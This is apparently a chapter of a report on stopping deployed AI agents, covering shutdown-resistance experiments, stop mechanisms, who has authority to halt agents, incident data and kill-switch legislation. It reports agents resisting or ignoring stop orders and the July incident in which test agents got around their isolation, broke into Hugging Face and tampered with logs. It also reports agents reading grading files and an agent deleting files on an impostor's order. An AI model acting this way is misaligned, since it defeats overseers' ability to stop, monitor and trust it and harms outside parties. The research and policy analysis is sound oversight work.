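In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered a less alarming explanation. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that requesting the next problem would shut the machine down. To comply, it had to request the problem anyway and lose the chance to submit its answers. They ran each version 1,000 times.

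| What the model was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The 7% covers only runs in which the model immediately requested the next problem. Anything else counted as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early, so the other 93% of runs were not necessarily sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time, over 500 runs each, when the instructions put shutdown first.

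Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the model was unsure which of two instructions took priority. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more when threatened with replacement. In 33% of the failures without advance warning, and 89% of those with it, the model's written reasoning also included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

Clearer instructions did not always eliminate resistance, however. Palisade's own clarified wording only reduced it, and Google DeepMind found the same when it tried that wording in its own version of the task. An owner has no easy way to know in advance which wording will be enough. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that this creates a real risk of accidents and say resistance could return in a modified version of their test.

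A critic commenting on their post objected that the explanation misses the main concern, which is that the model reasoned like the robot fetching coffee. The critic argued that the clearer instruction outweighed that reasoning in one case but left it intact for others. One of the researchers replied that an agent can reason this way about its current task without having learned to preserve itself in general, and that the experiment gives no evidence of that general tendency.

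The two sides disagree more about what the experiment predicts than about the experiment itself. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, also points to unfinished work as the cause. The ambiguity explanation is convincing for most of the behaviour in this test, but less so for the small fraction of responses in *ShutdownMod* in which agents confirmed a plain order to stop and still put the task first.

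### Pressure to continue

Someone may also urge an agent to ignore a stop order. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes 67 such scenarios in a larger safety benchmark. In each, a person or a monitoring system orders a pause, cancellation or manual review of a job such as moving warehouse stock or dispensing medication. A second AI model then urges the agent to continue, for example because a deadline is close or the job is nearly done. This second model is not allowed to claim that anyone has withdrawn the order. An agent fails if it continues the job or resumes without permission, even if it says it has paused.

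The tests covered 12 models, with up to four exchanges in each run. One of the AI judges rated 12.3% of the interruption runs unsafe on average. Most of the unsafe runs came from Llama-3.3-70B, which failed 91.0% of the time. Doubao-Seed-1.6 failed 24.6% of the time, and the other ten each failed less than 10%. GLM-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had no failures.

An explicit stop was one of the benchmark's easier challenges, with a failure rate below the overall 47.1%. The same judge recorded a much higher failure rate, 84.7%, when agents had to act on a correction. That result depends heavily on the judge, because the benchmark's main judge placed corrections among the categories with relatively few failures. The scenarios used simulated tools, and they show whether an agent can hold to a stop under pressure, not how often anyone would apply that pressure.

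In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 agents would behave harmfully without a hostile request. The generated workplace scenarios always included a safe way to proceed and covered five possible motives for harm, one of which was resisting shutdown or restrictions. Harmful behaviour was common across the models, and its rate varied with the motive. The results aren't directly comparable with Palisade's. Palisade counted interference with a shutdown, while Chen and colleagues counted actions such as deceiving someone or leaking private data, whether or not the agent had disobeyed an order to stop.

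Even these scenarios don't represent ordinary work, because the generator gave each one facts that might tempt an agent to do harm, such as pressure or a convenient shortcut, and discarded scenarios that did not meet its criteria. The results therefore don't show how often a deployed agent would resist a stop. Measuring that would require counting real stop orders and recording what followed them. Even a low rate could matter to a large operator, since if agents disobeyed 1% of 1,000 stop orders, ten would still be running.

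### Stopping the agent by force

Munirathinam also tested a stop that did not depend on the agent. A program inside the harness checked every tool result for the order's fixed opening line and ended the run as soon as that line appeared. On a simulated task with six models, this stopped all 120 runs before the agents took any further action. When the agents had to decide for themselves, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs and took a total of 195 further actions after the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of the 28 stops, and the other five models stopped in only 8 of 100 runs.

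The perfect score follows from the design, because the model never gets another turn after the order arrives. The test mainly shows that the program worked with six different models and stopped none of the 60 runs that received no order. Like OpenAI's Control Room, the program works whether or not the model is willing to stop, but only inside a harness the operator controls. An impostor who could insert the right line into a tool result could also stop the agent.

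A forced stop also gives the agent no chance to clean up. Munirathinam's proposed standard lets an obedient agent take the smallest further step needed to reach a safe state. An operator could combine a stop request with a forced stop by sending the request first and ending the run ten seconds later. If the payment agent ignored the request, it could make at most two more payments in that time.

Another option is to block only some of the agent's tools. Jia and colleagues suggest a lock that disables the tools for continuing a job once someone orders a stop. The agent could then still be able to cancel queued work or save its place. The designer would have to decide in advance which tools count as continuing. If an agent has cancelled a traveller's old hotel but not yet booked the new one, it needs the booking tool both to continue the job and to reach a safe state.

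## Who may order a stop, and how stops are misused or withheld

A harness can end a run whether or not the agent agrees, but somebody has to decide when it should. The ability to stop an agent and the authority to do so often belong to different people. The cloud company hosting the payment agent could switch it off at any moment, but has no right to decide whether suppliers get paid. The accountant has that right but may have no access to the controls.

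### Four questions about any stop

Perez asks four questions about arrangements for stopping a system: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. Evidence is a sign of trouble, such as the bank's error message, and the last question asks whose reading of that sign carries weight. A clerk might recognise a wrong account number, but that won't help if the company listens only to the agent's vendor.

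| Question | Escalator | Aircraft coming in to land | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The whole escalator | The landing, by climbing away | Payments not yet sent |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | The pilots | The accountant, and anyone else the company names |
| On what evidence? | A danger that anyone can see | An approach outside set limits | A bank error or a wrong account number |
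| Whose knowledge counts? | Any passer-by's | The pilots' | Unclear, since the bank, the company and the vendor each see part of the problem |

The question of who may order a stop is easiest to answer for an escalator, yet in the Boston accident none of the riders who passed the trapped man pressed the stop button. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, so at least some were willing to help.

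Pilots do little better, despite far more training. If an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high, they are supposed to abandon the landing and climb away, which is called going around. According to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though they have working controls, clear authority, a rule for when to act and the expertise to apply it.

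Perez's questions establish whether someone could rightly stop a system, but not whether they will. Aviation addresses this gap with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. Another remedy is to make stopping the default, as OpenAI's August deadlines do when nobody can show that an alert is false.

People can also act on a misreading of good evidence. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, pressure alarms reached the control room, but staff blamed a long-standing problem with water in the pipes. The real cause was a toxic chemical, and four workers died.

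Sometimes the person who recognises the danger has no authority to act. In US chemical plants, workers other than the qualified operators may only refuse work they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a refinery fire in 2012, California let every refinery employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and let the operator in charge order one. A company could use the same rule for stopping its AI agents. Anyone who answers suppliers' calls could recommend stopping an agent's payment run, and the accountant would decide whether to stop it.

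### What was missing when nobody stopped the system

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often harmful AI gets stopped. He started with 1,400 incidents and removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. He did not count a system as stopped if a company withdrew it after the harm was complete.

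In the other 241 incidents, the stop usually came from an institution. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. A built-in technical cutoff worked in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either nobody had the legal authority to use or require an existing means of stopping the system, or no such means existed.

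| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Economic harms include fraud, and informational harms include deepfakes. When Perez sorted the same incidents by how autonomously the system acted, the authority to order a stop was missing in 87% of cases involving ordinary tools but only 14% of those involving agentic systems. This suggests that agents mainly lack the technology for a stop. However, that finding rests on 35 incidents. Of the 30 that lacked the technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. The finding is therefore weak evidence about an agent that pays suppliers, which its owner can usually stop by revoking a password.

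In the first round, two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents independently. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 for the first judgement and 0.32 for the second, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez resolved the disagreements under rules he had fixed in advance, and decided the cases involving agentic systems or physical harm himself.

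Agreement between the models didn't guarantee a correct answer either. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen from the harder and more serious ones, and changed the answer for 5. He has no agreement figure for the choice between missing authority and missing technology. That choice also depended heavily on a coding rule that treated deepfakes and similar material spread through platforms as a legal gap. A reader who thinks that platforms lack reliable technology to screen such material would classify many of these cases as missing technology instead.

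The 80% figure is also narrower than it seems, because the database collects things that went wrong and is unlikely to include an agent that someone stopped before it did any harm. The finding that institutions made most of the recorded stops is more reliable, because they made 209 of the 241.

### Stops ordered by the wrong party

An agent that obeys stop orders too readily is also a risk. Shapira and colleagues documented such a case in *Agents of Chaos*. As Perez recounts it, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges. It had identified him mainly by his display name and the tone of the conversation.

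The shutdown was probably the least harmful of these actions, since an owner can restart an agent. Deleted files may be permanently lost, and whoever holds the administrator privileges can lock the owner out. A channel for emergency stops would be safer if it accepted only orders to stop.

An attacker can also target the stop mechanism itself, as in the 2017 attack on the Saudi plant's safety controllers. Someone with that kind of access could prevent a necessary shutdown or cause a needless one. Similarly, an intruder who controlled a central service for stopping all of a company's agents could halt every agent at once or keep a dangerous one running, so the service needs stronger protection than any single agent.

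Rivals may have a motive to stop an agent that is working properly. A competitor who could halt a shop's bidding agent a minute before an auction closed might win at a low price. If the system kept no record of who ordered the stop, the shop might never find out.

Many wrongful stops need no skill. Perez reports that one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes per alarm. Washington's transit authority once did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters might press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

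### Open and authenticated stops

A stop that anyone can use is fast and doesn't depend on finding a particular person. An authenticated stop requires the person giving the order to prove their identity and their right to give it. This protects against strangers and pranksters, but it can exclude the only person able to help. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account.

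Whether a stop button should require a login depends partly on the cost of a needless stop. Suppose the payment agent is working through a long list of corrupted account numbers, and an employee needs two minutes to log in. The agent makes 24 more payments in that time. If recovering each payment costs $50, the login costs the company 24 × $50 = $1,200 for each real fault. If a needless stop costs $20, a button that needs no login is cheaper as long as people press it needlessly fewer than 60 times for each real fault.

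An agent that controls a hospital's medicine supply is a different case, because a single needless halt could do as much harm as the fault it was meant to prevent. Requiring authentication to stop such an agent makes sense, provided that someone with the right credentials is always on duty.

A company could also let anyone pause an agent for ten minutes, but allow only an authenticated manager to extend the pause, shut the agent down for good or delete its data. A prankster could then cause little more than a delay, although the company would need to limit repeated pauses.

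Railways already divide the authority to order a stop in this way. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely.

This arrangement can fail if nobody answers the passengers. In 2013 a carriage on the London Underground filled with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little response and could not open the doors. About thirteen, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. If an agent's stop button only sends a request to a manager, the person who pressed it needs to know that the request arrived and what is happening. Otherwise they may try something more drastic, such as unplugging a server.

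Tests of signed requests by Biyani and colleagues suggest that authentication may also make agents more likely to obey legitimate orders. Perez argues that the check should happen outside the agent. The agent should not be able to decide whether a valid order binds it, or to disable the mechanism that carries out the order.

Even perfect authentication leaves open who should hold the credentials. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises this question for AI built into business software, where the decision to stop it might belong to the vendor or to the customer's chief information officer. The customer knows what a halt would disrupt, but the vendor may know about a danger that affects thousands of customers.

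### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government made that decision for a vendor and all its customers. Anthropic had just released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

| Date and US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
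| June 11, evening | Amazon shows officials a report on bypassing the safeguards |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials call Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written directive |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The government lets some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the restrictions |
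| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The account of the 1 p.m. call comes from a source at Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official agreed that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. Anthropic complied only after the written directive, and users lost access about four hours and 40 minutes later. An agent acting every five seconds would take about 3,350 actions in that time.

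The directive was an export control that covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so the only stop it could carry out at short notice also cut off Americans. A system that could separate users by nationality would have limited the interruption to foreign users.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or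 pausing access.

They also disagreed about whose judgement should count. The report came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called officials. Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, who thought the government's response was out of proportion to the report's contents. No independent body had ruled on the question before the models went offline. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

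Anthropic called the withdrawal a recall of a commercial model. For the agents that used the model, it meant a sudden replacement. Radar's *Stranded in the Slow Zone* describes what happened to Gene Kim, who writes about software operations and had built a personal archive run by several long-lived agents. Two of them switched from Fable 5 to an older model, Opus 4.8, in mid-conversation and kept working.

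Kim already knew that Opus struggled with some of the tools that Fable had built. He turned off twelve timers across two agents and the list of scheduled jobs, but one job still ran at three in the morning. An agent running on Opus labelled its log entries as Fable's all day, so someone reading the log would not have known that the model had changed. Kim restored the system within a few hours, using instructions that Fable had mostly written but never filed.

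This is one person's account of a personal project and may not reflect other users' experience, but it shows that withdrawing a model doesn't necessarily stop the agents that depend on it. Automatic replacement helps a customer who wants to avoid an interruption. It would be dangerous if the agent's instructions were the problem, because the replacement model would keep following them.

Access to the models returned in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's letter of June 26 cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" but mentioned no change for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government on a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and faster reports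 of serious bypasses. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the controls had been eased.

When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it also acted on preliminary evidence, within days of the second fatal crash. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Perez points out that the directive against Anthropic remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated. Other developers therefore can't tell from it what would trigger a similar order or what they would have to do to end one.

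Governments can also order stops that are too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department issued a second order with the same effect, and rigs left the Gulf of Mexico. Court review may therefore fail to end a mistaken stop, or come too late to prevent the harm it causes.

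### Current law

Laws rarely settle who may stop an AI system. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop provisions in only seven. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem. If those are counted as one, the share is still only seven of 28.

Of the seven laws, two are from China, two are from South Korea, and one each is from the European Union, Vietnam and California. Only the EU's AI Act, one of the South Korean laws and the Vietnamese law cover stopping a system in operation. The South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The Vietnamese law lets authorities require a temporary suspension in response to a serious incident.

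Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that the person overseeing them can use "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" to halt them in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state. Article 26(5) requires an organisation using such a system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Public authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn from the market, but nothing lets them order someone to press the stop button.

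Many agents fall outside Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no legal category for agents and that an agent's duties depend on what it does. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that processes invoices generally isn't, unless it assesses people's creditworthiness. The payment agent therefore probably needs no stop button under Article 14.

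The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the rules for high-risk systems. When Article 14 binds providers depends on the final form of those amendments.

In the United States, no law written for AI lets an authority halt a running system. The executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 sets up voluntary cooperation before models are released and does not authorise mandatory licensing. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither state's law gives the recipient of a report the power to stop the model. California's legislature passed a broader bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but the governor vetoed it.

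Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill this gap. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) summarises the bill's main duty as maintaining the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut" down the most powerful AI systems.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* sets out the details. The bill would cover systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offered them to outside users and earned at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after certain incidents:

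- The system sabotages an instruction to shut down.
- It hides its abilities or actions from monitoring.
- It pursues a goal that its developer never intended.
- Its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

The order would have to be proportionate, so the government might first tell a company to restrict access or disable one ability. The company would carry out the order itself, keep the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied, which officials could check through audits or inspections. These rules answer Perez's questions about authority and evidence more fully than current American law does. Some of the triggers would still be hard to apply, because a system that hides its actions also hides the evidence needed to justify stopping it.

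The bill could also require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. That would protect hospitals and banks from a sudden loss of service. Gene Kim's experience suggests that customers would need to test the replacement in advance, and that any change of model should be clearly visible in an agent's records.

A different proposal in the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide whether to use it. On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul objected that an open-ended requirement might affect search engines and medical software. He proposed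 a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected, saying it would cause further delay.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a third bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". In mid-September, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) found no timetable for a vote on the Senate's AI bills. Congress had still not enacted any law for stopping AI systems when Perez finished his survey in early October.

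Even the AI Kill Switch Act would affect most agents only indirectly, because it applies to large companies that run models, and few businesses that use agents would meet its thresholds. If Homeland Security ordered the developer to cut off the payment agent's model, the company using the agent would still have to cancel any payments already scheduled at the bank.

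## What outsiders can observe about a deployed agent

Before a supplier or a government can ask anyone to stop an agent, it has to know that the agent exists and who runs it. An outsider may want to know what an agent has done, whose it is, or whether a claim about the agent's mode is true.

An agent's effects are usually the easiest thing for outsiders to see. A supplier that receives the same payment twice can see the mistake on its bank statement. To find out whose agent made the payment, the supplier needs something that links the payment to a person or company, such as the payer's name on the transfer. Claims about the agent's mode are even harder to check. If the paying company says that its agent now only drafts payments and a clerk sends them, the supplier's bank statement looks the same whether or not this is true.

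### Who knew what in July 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, each company had information the other lacked. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | | An alert leads staff to a test whose agents are behaving unexpectedly, and they let it continue |
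| July 16 | Announces that it has stopped an intrusion by AI agents, but does not know which model they used | |
| July 17 | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| July 19 | | Another alert shows unexpected behaviour in a test, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Confirms that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI has found | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
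| July 21 | | Announces this publicly |

Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack's effects and used its own AI tools to go through more than 17,000 logged events in hours. Its later report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system was at work, but not whether it used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a model that anyone could download. It first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used a downloadable model on its own computers instead.

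OpenAI knew that it was testing its own agents, but did not know that they had reached Hugging Face. The two companies made the connection by comparing private records on July 20, four days after Hugging Face's announcement and 11 days after the first action in its reconstruction. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face's evidence included the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

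The test was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but agents began getting around that restriction on July 8. An official who asked about the test on July 10 might have received an accurate description of its design and still been misled about what the agents were doing.

### Existence and ownership

The table shows the five facts of deployment posture for the agent that pays suppliers, if the company gets its model from an outside provider. If the company runs a downloadable model on its own computers, no provider sees anything.

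| Fact | Company running the agent | Model provider | Supplier | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That it is running | Knows, if it keeps a register of agents | Sees requests for text | Knows only if someone discloses it | Learns from reports or inquiries |
| Whose it is | Knows | Knows who holds the account | Sees the payer's name | Can ask the company or the bank |
| What it may do | Sees the permission settings | Sees the tools described in the requests | Cannot see | Can ask for the settings |
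| What mode it is in | Can check logs and trace the agent's actions | Can infer some of it from recent requests | Sees only completed payments | Can examine past records |
| Whether it can be recalled | Can find out through a drill | Knows whether it can cut off the model | Knows whether it still has the money | Can ask for a test |

A rival usually sees less than any of them. It can observe what the company publishes and any effects that reach the market, such as a sudden change in bids. A regulator's access depends on its legal powers, and the regulator first has to know which company to ask.

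Websites can recognise some agents by their browser labels and internet addresses, but only 7 of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues published stable labels and address ranges that a website could check. A published label identifies only the traffic that carries it. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, publishes labels for its automated visitors, but Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic labels to avoid blocks. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

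Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires, in some cases, telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. Nannini and colleagues list the article among the rules for customer-service, coding, sales and research agents, but not for agents that process invoices, so a supplier might never learn that an agent paid its invoice. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms for building agents generally leave disclosure to the customers who deploy the agents.

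Knowing that a visitor is an agent doesn't reveal whose it is. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose three tools for this:

- Identity binding confirms the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions.
- Certification makes, verifies and revokes claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has.
- An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and carries its certificates.

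Identity binding has been compared to a car's licence plate, which connects the car to a driver through a registry. An agent's ID is easier to remove than a licence plate, because metadata can get lost when someone copies the content it is attached to, and people may be able to remove watermarks. An ID is also useless to a website that can't recognise it.

An ID scheme would probably not have let Hugging Face identify who was responsible for the July intrusion. The agents were not supposed to be on the internet, and they used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users, so the account names in the logs were those of uninvolved people. If every legitimate agent had carried an ID, Hugging Face could at least have treated traffic without one as suspicious.

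Whether anyone can require agents to have an ID depends on where the agents meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings. A company can set rules for all the agents inside its own systems. Several companies can agree on rules for a shared marketplace, which could refuse entry to any agent without an ID. On the open internet, no central authority can impose such a rule, and an agent may deal with unknown parties.

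### Authority, mode and recall

Outsiders can't reliably infer what an agent is authorized to do from its product name. Chan and colleagues point out that running copies of the same agent can have different users, tools and memories, and may behave differently. For example, one copy of a payment agent might be able to send up to $500 and another up to $50,000. A useful certificate therefore has to cover a particular copy, and someone has to revoke it when that copy's permissions change.

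An agent's log is the usual evidence of its mode, but even the user may see little of the log. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents provided detailed records of their actions and reasoning, and 6 more showed summarised reasoning. Another 12 had no usage monitoring, or only warned users who had reached their usage limit.

A full log can also miss important actions. In *AgentSpy* (2026), Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues describe an agent that runs a script which reads the user's private keys and uploads them. The agent's log shows one command but not the files the script read or the computers it contacted. Their system runs the agent in an isolated environment and records every program the agent or its scripts start, every file they open and every computer they contact.

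The evaluation covered 77 tasks, with three runs of each. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the usual tests, the agent did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the grading files in 7%. In a separate security test, the system's general rules detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. Monitoring did not significantly slow the agent.

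Such a trace doesn't depend on what the agent reports about itself. That matters because agents tried to tamper with logs in the July incident, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But only someone who controls the agent's environment can record the trace, so a supplier would have to trust the company's copy. The trace may also be too long for a person to read, as Hugging Face's was. Kolt (2025) argues more generally in *Governing AI Agents* that conventional monitoring may not work for agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale.

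Whether an action can still be recalled is the one fact that an outsider may know better than the agent's owner. The bank knows whether the 60 seconds for withdrawing a payment have passed, while the company's software may show an old status. Most outsiders can learn about an agent's stop controls only from the documentation, which can show that a stop button exists but not whether it works. Staufer and colleagues found that four of the 30 agents had no documented way to stop them despite running autonomously. Some business platforms let a customer stop all of its agents at once but not an individual agent.

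### What developers publish

Developers' reports are often the only source for a rival or a member of the public. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 in total, and could not find 227. Of the missing pieces, 135 concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, more than half of the 240 they looked for on those subjects.

| Type of agent | Safety fields with no public information | Share |
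|---|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat agents with tools | 42 of 96 | 44% |

Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about third-party testing. Claude Code was the only one with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

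A company may have tested its agent even if the field is empty. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and they made substantive comments on just four of the agents. A buyer comparing two products therefore often couldn't tell an untested agent from one whose developer kept the results private.

Even a detailed safety report may describe only the model. Most of the agents relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Testing the model alone can't show what happens when a harness connects it to a company's email and bank account.

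The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), similarly found that developers gave ample information about what their agents could do but limited information about safety. The second edition used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure improved. The second edition also predates products such as OpenAI's Dots.

### Agents inside AI companies

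An internal deployment is an AI system that only its developer can use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why these systems are especially hard for outsiders to observe. Outsiders can learn about a released product from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. But an internal system has no outside users to report a problem, so outsiders usually depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

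Internal agents may also have more authority and fewer safeguards than public ones. They might be able to edit the company's code or start training new models. The agents in the July intrusion relied mainly on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The public learned about the model only after the agents had damaged another company's security.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best AI systems private. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company could use its best AI to speed up its own research and widen its lead. It might then release fewer systems to the public. If so, rivals and regulators would know least about the most capable agents.

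Kwon and Casper compared how laws and proposals treated internal deployment as of January 2026. SB 53 is a California law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act is a similar New York law, and the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is a federal bill.

| Rules | Coverage of internal use | Reporting | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Explicit | Summaries of internal use every quarter, and incidents within 15 days | No register of the developers it covers, and no independent verification |
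| New York's RAISE Act | Explicit | Summaries of internal use every quarter, and incidents within 72 hours | A register of developers but not of their internal systems, and no independent verification |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Likely when a company puts a system into service for its own use, with an exemption for systems used only for scientific research | Serious incidents, and a general safety framework | Detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
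| US federal bill | No enforcement until external release | Regulators could demand code, data and models | Regulators would need to know which companies to investigate |

Both state laws leave important terms undefined, including how "extensively" a company must use a system internally before some duties apply. The summaries go to the authorities in confidence and do not include the underlying test data. They could help an agency notice that a company's use of agents is growing, but they can't show what an agent is doing at a given moment. California's law, unlike New York's, protects certain employees who report problems, which may be the best chance of finding out that a summary is wrong.

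The European rules require a provider to reassess a high-risk general-purpose model when its capabilities change materially, but they let the provider decide which changes count. Internal systems can change continuously, without the numbered releases that would prompt an outsider to ask for a new assessment.

### Why a declared posture is weak evidence

A company's description of its agent may stop being true a minute after the company gives it. Suppose the company tells its bank that its agent only drafts payments, but lets the agent send them for ten minutes a day. At one payment every 5 seconds, the agent could send 120 a day. An inspector who checks at one random moment each day has a 10/1,440 chance, or about 0.7%, of checking while the agent can send payments. Over 30 daily checks, the chance of catching this at least once is about 19%. Continuous records would be much better evidence,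 as long as neither the company nor the agent could edit them.

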